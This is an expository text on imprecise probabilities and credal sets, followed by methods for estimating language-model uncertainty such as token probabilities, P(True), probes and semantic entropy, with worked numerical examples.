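Not everyone agrees on which sets to allow. Levi wanted a credal set to include every weighted average of its members, since each average is a possible compromise between them. Suppose one member gives heads a probability of 1/3 on each of two tosses, another gives 2/3, and both treat the tosses as independent. Their equal mixture gives heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss, but it gives two heads 5/18, or about 0.28, where independence would require 0.25. The first toss is therefore evidence about the second under the mixture, though not under either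 original member. Levi's requirement thus rules out a set whose members all agree that the tosses are independent but differ about the chance of heads.

### An interval that narrows with evidence

The statistician Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gave the field its name, worked out how such a set can learn from repeated trials. His imprecise beta model suits a coin whose chance of heads could be anything. Each member of the set starts with a beta distribution, a standard kind of distribution over the coin's possible biases. It has two settings, an average t and a strength s, and works as though the forecaster had already seen s tosses, a fraction t of them heads. After k heads in n real tosses, the forecast for the next toss is

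(k + st) / (n + s).

Walley's set fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1. With s = 2, the forecasts fill the interval

[k/(n + 2), (k + 2)/(n + 2)].

With no data, the interval for the probability of heads is [0, 1]. After a single toss that lands heads, it is [0.33, 1]. It narrows to [0.42, 0.58] after 5 heads in 10 tosses and to [0.49, 0.51] after 50 heads in 100. A precise forecaster who started with t = 0.5 would have said 50% before any tosses, after the 10 and after the 100. That forecast doesn't show how much evidence supports it, as the width of the interval does.

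Using the model means assuming that the tosses are independent, with a fixed chance of heads, and choosing a value for s. With s = 1, the interval after 5 heads in 10 tosses would be [0.45, 0.55]. The width is always s/(n + s), where n is the number of tosses, so it doesn't depend on how they came out.

The width of an interval does not always measure the weight of evidence, although Walley tentatively suggested that it might. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample in which one witness says that a coin is biased towards heads and another, equally reliable, says that it is biased towards tails. Their conflict can leave a wide interval even though there is plenty of evidence. To interpret a wide interval, one has to know whether evidence is missing or in conflict.

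### Two puzzles about learning

One objection to credal sets is that if a set represents complete ignorance, no evidence can narrow it. Suppose the forecaster with the lopsided coin starts with every possible value of w from 0 to 1. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 9, so ten heads in a row multiply them by about 3.5 billion, which would convince almost anyone. But the set includes initial odds of one in a trillion and lower. Whatever the data, each final value can be reached from some starting value, so w still ranges from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

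Walley accepted the result. He saw complete ignorance as a trivial state and didn't expect a model of it to be useful in practice. Data can still narrow almost complete ignorance. If w starts anywhere between 0.01 and 0.99, three heads in a row raise the lower limit to 0.88. His own beta model also avoids inertia. It starts with the interval [0, 1] for the next toss, but every member has the weight of only two imaginary tosses, so real tosses soon outweigh them. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that total ignorance is never a legitimate starting point. Others would change the updating rule to drop members of the set that made the observed data extremely improbable.

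These repairs work, but each requires choosing a number that the evidence doesn't supply, such as the 0.01, the strength of 2 or the point where a member drops out. This weakens the argument that sets avoid arbitrary precision, though a forecaster could choose cautiously and check whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

The other puzzle is dilation, in which learning something makes an interval wider. The philosopher Roger White gave an example in 2010. Suppose an observer knows nothing about a statement X. Someone who knows whether X is true takes a fair coin and writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. They then paint over the markings that show which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with "X" facing up. How confident should the observer be that it landed heads?

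Before looking, the observer gave heads exactly 0.5, since the coin is fair. Seeing "X" on top reveals that "the coin landed heads" and X are either both true or both false. Let x be the probability that a member of the observer's credal set gives to X. The probability that "X" lands on top is 0.5x + 0.5(1 − x), which is 0.5 whatever x is. The probability of heads given that result is therefore

0.5x / 0.5 = x.

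Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can the probability of heads. If "not X" had landed on top, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1. So the observer knows before looking at the coin that the probability of heads will change from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1, whichever side is up.

White takes this as a sign of a problem with credal sets, because seeing an unknown statement seems irrelevant to whether a fair coin landed heads. The example also appears to violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present beliefs to match what they expect to believe later. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that combining Joyce's account of credal sets with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of Joyce's account would have to give up Reflection or admit that the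 rational probabilities in White's case are precise.

Defenders reply that seeing "X" is irrelevant only if x is exactly 0.5. Seeing it on top is strong evidence for heads if X is very probably true, and for tails if X is very probably false. The observer doesn't know which kind of evidence they have received. Each member of the set also satisfies Reflection, because the average of x and 1 − x is 0.5. The sets after seeing "X" and after seeing "not X" are different, even though they have the same interval for heads.

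The algebra is consistent, and the oddity comes from summarising a set of probabilities by one interval. This answers the charge of incoherence reasonably well, but it is a problem for anyone who hoped to measure ignorance by the interval's width. The observer has gained information and lost none, yet the interval for heads has gone from a single point to the widest possible range.

### Choosing with a credal set

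With a precise probability, a person can choose the option with the highest expected payoff. A credal set gives each option a range of expected payoffs, and several rules exist for comparing them:

- Maximin selects the option whose lowest expected payoff is highest.
- E-admissibility, the core of Levi's rule, allows an option if at least one member of the set ranks it best.
- Maximality, which Walley favoured, excludes an option only if some single alternative has a higher expected payoff under every member.
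- Interval dominance excludes an option only if the lowest expected payoff of some alternative is above the option's highest.

Suppose that the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and that someone may choose one of the five options below.

| Option | Expected payoff | Maximin | E-admissibility | Maximality | Interval dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if heads | $3.00 to $7.00 | no | yes | yes | yes |
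| $10 if tails | $3.00 to $7.00 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| $4.50 for certain | $4.50 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| $9 if heads | $2.70 to $6.30 | no | no | no | yes |
| $6 if heads | $1.80 to $4.20 | no | no | no | no |

Interval dominance keeps the $9 bet because its highest expected payoff, $6.30, is above the certain $4.50. This is too lenient, because the $10 bet on heads has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the set. The rule compares only the ends of the ranges, so it does not account for both bets depending on the same coin.

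The other rules treat the certain $4.50 differently. Maximin selects it because each $10 bet could have an expected payoff as low as $3. E-admissibility excludes it because, under any precise probability, one of the $10 bets has an expected payoff of at least $5. Maximality allows it because neither $10 bet is better than the $4.50 under every probability in the set. But if the person may toss a separate, fair coin to choose between the $10 bets, the expected payoff is $5 under every probability in the set, so maximality also excludes the $4.50.

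If the set has only one member, all four rules amount to choosing the highest expected payoff. With more members, the rules can lead to different choices, so two people with the same credal set may act differently. This is a drawback for anyone who thinks beliefs should determine what to do. Levi, however, thought that sometimes no option is best.

The hardest cases involve choices made one after another. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) considers a person whose probability for rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The person knows that they will be offered both bets, one right after the other, and that their view of the weather won't change in between. Accepting both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

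Anyone with a precise probability will accept at least one bet, because A is worth taking if the chance of rain is below 60% and B if it is above 40%. For the person with the wide interval, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. When applied to each bet separately, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all permit this person to refuse A and then B, and so give up a guaranteed $5. If the person instead made a single choice among the four combinations of accepting and refusing, all three rules would forbid refusing both bets.

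Elga rejects several ways out. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint of the interval, 45%, but someone who finds it absurd to be exactly 45% confident should find it equally absurd to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45. Refusing A could narrow the interval to 60–80%, making B attractive. By the same reasoning, though, wearing a raincoat would make a person more confident of rain, although clothing is no evidence about the weather. The person could also plan to accept B after refusing A. But B has the same payoffs whether or not they have refused A, so Elga sees no reason why the refusal should matter to someone who cares only about money. He concludes that perfectly rational people have precise probabilities.

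Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, point out a gap in the argument in defence of maximin. A person who follows maximin and looks ahead will see that if they accept A, they'll go on to accept B, since that turns a possible expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. If they refuse A, they'll refuse B as well and end up with nothing. They therefore accept A. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his objection.

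He adds that maximin has its own problem, because it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid information. Suppose that, after White's coin is tossed, the observer may take a bet that wins $60 on heads and loses $50 on tails. Without looking at the coin, they value the bet at $5 and accept. If they look, their probability of heads spreads to [0, 1], the worst expected value becomes −$50, and they refuse. Knowing this, they'd pay up to $5 not to look. This can't happen to someone with a precise probability, since the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers their expected payoff.

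Other defenders accept that refusing both of Elga's bets can be rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reply by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also prove that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong. Refusing a certain $5 still looks like a mistake for a person who cares only about money and knows that both offers are coming. But the mistake can lie in the person's rule for choosing, so it doesn't show that the person was wrong to have no precise probability of rain.

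### Can a precise distribution do the same work?

Defenders of precision say that expressing ignorance requires none of this machinery. They point to resilience, the philosopher Brian Skyrms's term for how little a probability changes when new evidence arrives. The forecast for the fair coin is resilient because a practice toss leaves it unchanged, while the forecast for the lopsided coin is not. Resilience also reflects the amount of past data. If every bias is equally likely at first, one head raises the forecast for an untested coin from 50% to 67%. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to 50.5%.

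These differences come from a second-order distribution, which gives a probability to each possible chance of heads. It puts all its weight on 50% for the fair coin, and half on 10% and half on 90% for the lopsided coin. In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin illustrated the range of cases with three tennis matches. In the first, the players are known to be evenly matched; in the second, nobody has heard of either player; and in the third, one player is far better, but nobody knows which. The single forecast might be 50% for all three. Gärdenfors and Sahlin distinguished the matches by how reliable each candidate probability was, but a second-order distribution can also distinguish them, with a peak at 50% for the even match, a broad spread for the unknown players and weight at both ends for the mismatch.

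So a precise forecaster can distinguish the two coins, but can't justify preferring a bet on the fair coin when there is only one toss and no chance to learn. To value a bet on either coin, they average over the second-order distribution, which gives 50% in both cases. Whether this is a defect depends on whether Ellsberg's subjects were being reasonable. People who think they were need something beyond a second-order distribution and the usual rule of maximising expected payoff.

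Defenders of imprecise probabilities object more fundamentally that the second-order distribution assumes knowledge the forecaster lacks. If someone drew the lopsided coin at random from a box with 500 coins of each kind, the forecaster would have good evidence for giving each kind a weight of one half. If the coin just turned up, the equal weights reflect only that the forecaster knows of no difference between the sides. The 82% forecast after a head also depends on these weights. In a passage that Elga quotes, Joyce holds that the right response to ambiguous or incomplete evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all".

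Spreading probability evenly doesn't always express ignorance either, because the result depends on how one describes the quantity. Suppose a 100-kilometre journey takes between one and two hours, and nothing else is known. An even spread over times gives a 50% chance of it taking less than an hour and a half. But the average speed must be between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, and an even spread over speeds makes that chance 67%. The philosopher Jake Chandler uses this kind of case to argue that no precise distribution can represent having no opinion about both quantities. The set of all distributions can, though it is subject to inertia. Nothing in this example favours times over speeds, although defenders of precision may answer that the choice of description is itself evidence.

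Elga gives an example of sparse evidence in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. Nothing in this evidence supports a particular probability that the next object will be toothpaste, and there is no symmetry, as there is with a coin, from which to derive one. Elga agrees that an interval of probabilities is a very natural response, but he objects that nobody can explain how a rational person would act on it.

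The same complaint applies to credal sets. An interval from 10% to 80% has exact endpoints, and the evidence about the bag doesn't favour those over 12% and 77%. One might then ask for a set of sets, and so on without end. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that a single precise probability is the right place to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical answer instead, comparing the choice to deciding which bodies to include in a model of the tides, which must include the moon but can leave out Venus.

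On that view, the choice depends on how much evidence there is. After 100 tosses, a precise forecaster's 50% and Walley's [0.49, 0.51] lead to nearly the same decisions. Before the first toss, 50% and [0, 1] differ as much as they can, and the precise figure depends entirely on the starting assumption. A set is most useful at that point, if its user can accept a decision rule that is sometimes too cautious or too permissive. Precise forecasts also have an advantage in grading because they have strictly proper scoring rules. Teddy Seidenfeld and colleagues proved in 2012 that no single-number score for imprecise forecasts is strictly proper.

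## Reading uncertainty from token probabilities

A language model gives each possible next token a single probability, with no range to show how much evidence supports it. These probabilities still require the least extra computation of any uncertainty signal, because the model already computes them to write. To use them, an operator has to convert token probabilities into the probability of an answer, then work out what that probability measures.

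### Scoring an answer

To score an answer, a program gives the model the question followed by the answer and reads the probability the model assigns to each answer token. The basic score in the survey by Kang and colleagues is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, which equals the sum of their logarithms. The last token scored should be the marker that ends the answer. Without it, the score for "Washington" would include the probability of "Washington Irving".

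Suppose a model answers "Who was the first US president?" in only four ways, and each word is one token. The token counts below include the end marker.

| Answer | Probability | Sum of logs | Tokens | Per-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 0.32 | −1.14 | 2 | 0.57 |
| George Washington | 0.30 | −1.20 | 3 | 0.67 |
| It was George Washington | 0.28 | −1.27 | 5 | 0.78 |
| John Adams | 0.10 | −2.30 | 3 | 0.46 |

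The first three answers mean the same thing and together have a probability of 90%, so the entropy over the two meanings is 0.33 nats. The model looks less sure if each wording is counted separately, because the most likely string has a probability of only 32% and the entropy over the four strings is 1.31 nats.

The last column shows the effect of length normalization. The sum of log probabilities penalizes long answers, so many programs divide it by the number of tokens. The exponential of that average is the per-token score, and perplexity is 1 divided by that score. Normalization favours "It was George Washington" because its extra words are easy to predict. The per-token scores of the three correct wordings add up to 2.0, so they aren't probabilities and shouldn't be pooled. Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one word that matters. If a 20-token sentence contains a name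 with probability 0.2 and 19 other tokens with probability 0.99, its total probability is 0.17 but its per-token score is 0.91. It is therefore safer to add up the plain probabilities of the wordings first, and to normalize only when comparing answers of very different lengths.

Pooling also protects against changes in the prompt. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives the example of a model that assigns 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, but 0.20 and 0.40 under another with the same information. The most likely phrase changes, but the total for urgent care stays at 0.60. That total is the probability that the model will call the case urgent, which may differ from the probability that the case is urgent. Dixon uses cases with known probabilities to learn a correction, which might turn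 0.60 into 0.51. In tests with two models, probabilities obtained this way did better than the percentages the models printed, though the order of the evidence in the prompt still affected the results.

Listing wordings is practical only when the possible answers are short and known in advance. For open questions, researchers can sample answers and group them by meaning, or change the task so that each answer is a single token.

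### Multiple choice and self-assessment

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried the single-token approach on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, they labelled the options of multiple-choice questions with letters, so that the model only had to produce a letter. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of subjects, even on the popular misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. It was worse when the model had to write out an option in full.

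When the options are listed, however, a model only has to compare them. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and adding examples didn't fix this.

The researchers then let the model answer freely, showed it its own answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They call the probability of "True" P(True). Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Twenty examples improved its calibration, and on short-answer tasks, showing the model several of its other sampled answers also helped. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were then much more likely to be correct than answers in general.

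P(True) has an advantage on questions with several right answers. Heat, fuel and oxygen have to share a total probability of 1 as answers to the fire triangle question, but each can have a P(True) close to 1. But P(True) doesn't always separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The right P(True) for "the next toss will land heads" is 50% for both the fair coin and the lopsided one.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained a predictor of whether the model would answer a question correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". Its only input is the question. They sampled 30 answers to each training question and trained the model to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the predictor had an 86% chance of ranking a question the model usually got right above one it usually got wrong, where guessing would give 50%. After training on trivia alone, it scored 93% on arithmetic but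 only 61% on completing stories, 69% on writing Python functions and 62% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding the arithmetic, story and Python tasks to the training raised the GSM8K score to 75%.

P(IK) changes sensibly when the prompt adds new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article. But much of what it measures seems to be how hard a question is for any model. When the researchers compared two models with different training data, the first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it answered correctly and 41% on questions that only the second model answered correctly. The second model's averages were 48% and 41%.

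A high success rate can also come from luck. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number (a whole number above 1 that isn't prime) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 75% even if it had not learned what "composite" means.

Later results for open-ended questions were less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) removed the answer options from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The probability of the top option had become a better guide to correctness as models improved, but without the options, perplexity generally failed to predict which answers were right, in strong models as well as weak ones. When asked whether their answers were true, the models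 were poorly calibrated, and more capable models were no better.

### Why a calibrated model makes false statements

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a calibrated model must generate false statements about some kinds of fact. Their theorem covers arbitrary facts that nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that each training document contains at most one such fact, that the training data contain no errors and that the model writes without a prompt. They define calibration over whole statements, so the statements that the model generates with probability z must have an average probability of z in real text.

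The argument starts from how often new text contains a fact missing from the training data. We can estimate this by removing one training document and checking whether its fact appears in any of the others. If it doesn't, that fact would have been new to a model trained on the rest. The share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document therefore estimates how often the next document will contain a new fact. This is called the Good–Turing estimate.

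If the estimate is 20%, a calibrated model must give at least about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of these are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, because there are countless lunches that the person didn't eat. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to falsehoods. More exactly, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

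share of false statements ≥ M − C − 300·F/H − 7/√n,

where M is the share of facts seen once, C is the model's miscalibration, F and H are the numbers of true and plausible false statements, and n is the number of documents. With M at 20%, perfect calibration, a million documents and a million falsehoods for every fact, at least 19% of the model's statements are false.

The proof also assumes that unseen statements are about equally likely to be true, which fails when, for example, people eat the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala relax this assumption in several ways, but *Innovation* (2026) notes that one of the resulting bounds weakens as the training set grows and eventually guarantees nothing. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship experimentally and found that the size of the effects varied considerably with the model and the data. The formula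 is therefore more useful for identifying what raises or lowers the error rate than for predicting the rate itself.

False statements aren't inevitable under this theorem. A program that only repeated facts from its training data would make none, though it would be miscalibrated. Kalai and Vempala suggest that post-training similarly reduces false statements but worsens calibration. They also see no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules, or to invent references to books, since most real references appear many times in the training data. Models do invent references, so those errors must have other causes.

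A model to which the theorem applies may still be able to tell when it is inventing something. To show that their bound can't be much improved, Kalai and Vempala describe a program that memorises every fact in its training data and, at the rate M, outputs a random statement that it hasn't seen. The program is nearly calibrated and makes false statements at close to the minimum rate, yet it could label every invention as one, because it has a record of the facts it memorised. Its probabilities would also distinguish the inventions from those facts. If M is 20%, and there are 500,000 memorised facts and a trillion unseen statements, each memorised fact is eight million times as likely as each invention.

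### Knowable and unknowable tokens

Real language models have no such list, but their internal activations may contain something similar. Ahdritz and colleagues tested this by comparing a small model with a large one from the same family, mainly the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with the 30- or 65-billion-parameter version. They ran both on Wikipedia articles newer than the models' training data and selected tokens where the small model's prediction was uncertain, with an entropy between about 1.4 and 2.1 nats. They labelled this uncertainty epistemic if the large model gave almost all its probability to one token, because the token was evidently knowable, and aleatoric if the large model's entropy was about as high as the small one's.

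They then trained probes to predict the label from the small model's activations alone. Given one token of each kind, a linear probe told them apart 93–94% of the time, compared with 54% for the small model's entropy. Though trained only on Wikipedia, the probe scored 79–88% on computer code, European Parliament proceedings and posts from question-and-answer forums. For Pythia, another model family, it scored 87% on Wikipedia and 67–80% elsewhere.

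These figures overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens on which the large model was only fairly sure. With those included, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%, on a test where guessing gives 50%. They concede that their classifiers still miss too many of the tokens they should catch in ordinary text, where the two kinds of token aren't equally common.

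The labels depend on what the large model learned in training. If neither model's training data includes what someone had for lunch, both make uncertain predictions, and the method labels the small model's uncertainty aleatoric even though the question has a definite answer. Facts like this are the ones that lead to false statements in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. The probe therefore detects only uncertainty that a larger model would resolve, and misses some that other information could resolve.

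The experiment shows only that the activations hold information that the entropy of the output probabilities lacks. This is partly by design, since all the tokens came from a narrow range of entropy. Entropy also ignores which words are competing. In a sentence about who supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate, the small model's top candidates for the first name were "Max", "Arnold" and "Albert". A reader could guess from that list that the text called for one particular name, whereas "landscapes", "cities" and "people" after "Sweden has beautiful" suggest that several different words would fit. The full list of candidates and their probabilities might therefore hold much of what the probe found.

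Ahdritz and colleagues also devised a test that needs no large model. Suppose a model continues "Vänern is the largest lake in" with "Sweden" at probability 0.4, "Norway" at 0.4 and "Europe" at 0.2, an entropy of 1.05 nats. The program inserts a completed version of the sentence before the prompt, as if from a separate document, and computes the probabilities again. In the researchers' illustration, a hint that names Norway raises "Norway" to 0.9 and lowers the entropy to 0.39 nats. The model has treated the hint as evidence, as it should if it lacks knowledge and the question has one answer. If the prompt is "Sweden has beautiful", which has several valid continuations, the model should still give "cities" some probability after the hint "Sweden has beautiful landscapes". The program tries several hints and uses the lowest entropy as its score.

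This score distinguished the two kinds of token 68–71% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, compared with 52–56% for ordinary entropy. For Pythia models it was hardly better than guessing, apparently because they repeat a hint regardless of the text. The test can't show which answer is right, since a false hint works as well as a true one. But the test uses only token probabilities, so comparing these across prompts can reveal something about a model's ignorance that their entropy for a single prompt does not.

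### Training on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained predictors on answers they had graded as right or wrong, which avoided the need for a larger model. They used about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets, but 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the untrained methods. The benefit of more data shrank after about 5,000. A probe on the model's unchanged activations worked well for multiple choice. For open-ended questions, they also had to adjust the model by training a small number of added parameters.

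A good ranking of answers doesn't guarantee good calibration. In one comparison, penalising the adjusted model for departing from its original predictions cut the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy from 30 to 11 percentage points, but raised the share of pairs in which a right answer ranked above a wrong one only from 70% to 72%. These figures are averages over six models.

Much of what the predictors learn is about the question. When Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with unrelated wrong ones but kept the original grades, the adjusted model still did about as well as the probe, though clearly worse than with the real answers. A predictor built on Mistral 7B also judged the answers of LLaMA-2 7B better than one built on LLaMA-2 itself, which fits the small differences that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models. Operators can use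 an open model to judge the answers of a closed one, but these results weaken the idea that such predictors detect a model's private knowledge of its own limits.

The trained predictors also gave low confidence on questions that have no answer. Low confidence is a useful warning, but it doesn't tell the user whether looking something up would help. Grades show only whether an answer is right, so training on them doesn't teach a predictor to distinguish missing knowledge from an unanswerable question. The labels of Ahdritz and colleagues are meant to capture that distinction, but using them requires trusting a larger model.

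### Recent comparisons

Kang and colleagues compared many methods in 2025. The table shows how often some of them ranked a right answer from LLaMA-3 8B above a wrong one, on trivia, school mathematics and biographies containing many separate claims.

| Method | Trivia | Mathematics | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, weighted by importance to the answer | 76% | 73% | 66% |
| P(True) | 73% | 65% | 67% |
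| Trained predictor using the text and its token probabilities | 86% | 83% | 68% |
| Trained predictor using activations | 85% | 82% | 65% |

Training helps considerably on short answers but hardly at all on biographies. The predictor that sees only the text and its token probabilities does as well as the one that sees activations, which supports the suspicion that entropy loses information more than the probabilities themselves do. P(True)'s performance depends heavily on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it scored 83% on the mathematics problems.

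Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which provides more tokens over which to measure uncertainty. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) recorded the uncertainty at every token and summarised how it changed using a few features, such as its overall slope and its average early and late in the text. Uncertainty fell more steeply in correct solutions than in incorrect ones. For five models with up to 8 billion parameters, a simple classifier using these features ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 73–81% of the time on GSM8K. The first 300 tokens were enough to reach 80% for the best model. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the scores ranged from 52%, little better than guessing, to 80%.

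Grünefeld and colleagues class token entropy as aleatoric because they compute it with the model's parameters held fixed. For the epistemic part, they measure how much a token's probability would change if the parameters changed slightly. On its own, this measure predicted errors slightly less well than entropy did. Each problem has one right answer, so entropy that predicts wrong answers presumably reflects some ignorance, even though it is classed as aleatoric.

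## Measuring how much sampled answers disagree

When nobody can list a question's possible answers in advance, a program can ask the model the question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. The best-known way to do this is semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty*.

### From ten answers to one number

The program first samples several answers, often ten, at a temperature above zero. It then groups the answers that have the same meaning, gives each group a probability, and computes the entropy over the groups.

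Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. A separate language model checks this, using the question as well as the answers because "Paris" on its own implies nothing. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none of them matches. Ten answers therefore need at most 45 comparisons.

Suppose a model answers "Which country is Lake Vänern in?" ten times, with six answers meaning Sweden, three Norway and one Finland. The groups get probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is

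−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.90 nats.

If all ten answers mean Sweden, the semantic entropy is 0. It is also 0 if all ten mean Norway.

This example uses the discrete version, which only counts answers. Farquhar and colleagues use it when a provider doesn't reveal token probabilities, and find that it works about as well as their main version. The main version adds up the probabilities of the sampled sequences in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Kuhn and colleagues' original formula takes an unweighted average of the negative logarithms of the group probabilities. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives 1.34 nats instead of 0.90, so a threshold chosen for one implementation may not suit another.

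### Settings that change the result

Temperature has the most direct effect. If each answer about Vänern were a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the entropy of the answer distribution from 0.90 to 0.59 nats, and raising it to 2 would increase the entropy to 1.04 nats. Kuhn and colleagues found that higher temperatures made the samples more varied but less accurate, and that 0.5 worked best on trivia questions. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1, excluding the least likely tokens, and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. Changing the temperature can shift every score while leaving the questions ranked in much the same order, so it matters most to an operator who uses a fixed cut-off.

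The number of samples limits what the method can detect. With the discrete version, ten samples can't give an estimate above log 10, or 2.3 nats. They can also miss an answer. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, ten samples will all agree in 35% of cases, and the estimate will be 0 instead of 0.33 nats. Kuhn and colleagues found that they could often rank questions well with fewer than 20 samples.

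The model that judges entailment also makes mistakes. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, the model was right about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on the other. Sometimes it is unclear whether two answers should count as the same. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that gave the launch date of a British television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. If seven samples gave the date and three the year, the entropy would be 0.61 nats, even though all ten would be correct.

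For another task, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule would fix the date problem, but "1998" could then share a group with both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", which contradict each other. Because the program compares a new answer with only one member of a group, the result could depend on which answer came first.

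### How well it predicts mistakes

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open base models with up to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer, and 8,000 from TriviaQA, which does not. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, where guessing would score 0.5. With the largest model, semantic entropy scored 0.77 on CoQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA. It did better than the entropy of token sequences (with or without length normalization), the overlap in wording between answers, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true. The P(True) baseline was at a disadvantage because it used a smaller model and fewer worked examples than Kadavath and colleagues had.

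Much of the signal on trivia came from how many distinct meanings the model's answers had. Ten samples contained 3.9 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings, without any probabilities, scored 0.79 on trivia but only 0.66 on CoQA, so the probabilities helped more on CoQA.

Farquhar and colleagues focused on a narrower class of answers, which they call confabulations. These are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random numbers used for sampling. For example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets may sometimes name the right variant and sometimes a similar wrong one. They tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school arithmetic. Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.790 over the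 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a predictor trained on the model's activations. Its average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

The predictor was trained on only 400 graded answers per dataset. Kapoor and colleagues later used 1,000 graded answers and outperformed untrained methods, so the comparison doesn't settle whether training is worthwhile. Semantic entropy still has the practical advantage of needing no graded answers. The trained predictor also performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

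Longer texts need extra steps because samples can differ and still all be true. Asked twice for the next sentence of a biography, a model may describe the person's family the first time and their profession the second. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 split each biography into separate claims and write six questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times, and the program averaged the semantic entropy over the questions. This replaces a request that has many good responses with narrow questions that should each have one. On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, 45 of them false, the method generally did better than P(True) and than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better once the program rejected more than the most doubtful fifth of the claims. Most of the method's errors came from questions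 that missed the point of the claim.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Their tests still count such mistakes as errors, so the researchers regard their scores as a lower limit on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also say they don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

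Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. Farquhar and colleagues say it detects hallucinations caused by a lack of knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) treats it as an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, the label that Grünefeld and colleagues give to token entropy. Under either label, variation in the sampled answers to a question with one right answer reflects ignorance, as it does with token entropy.

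### Questions with several right answers

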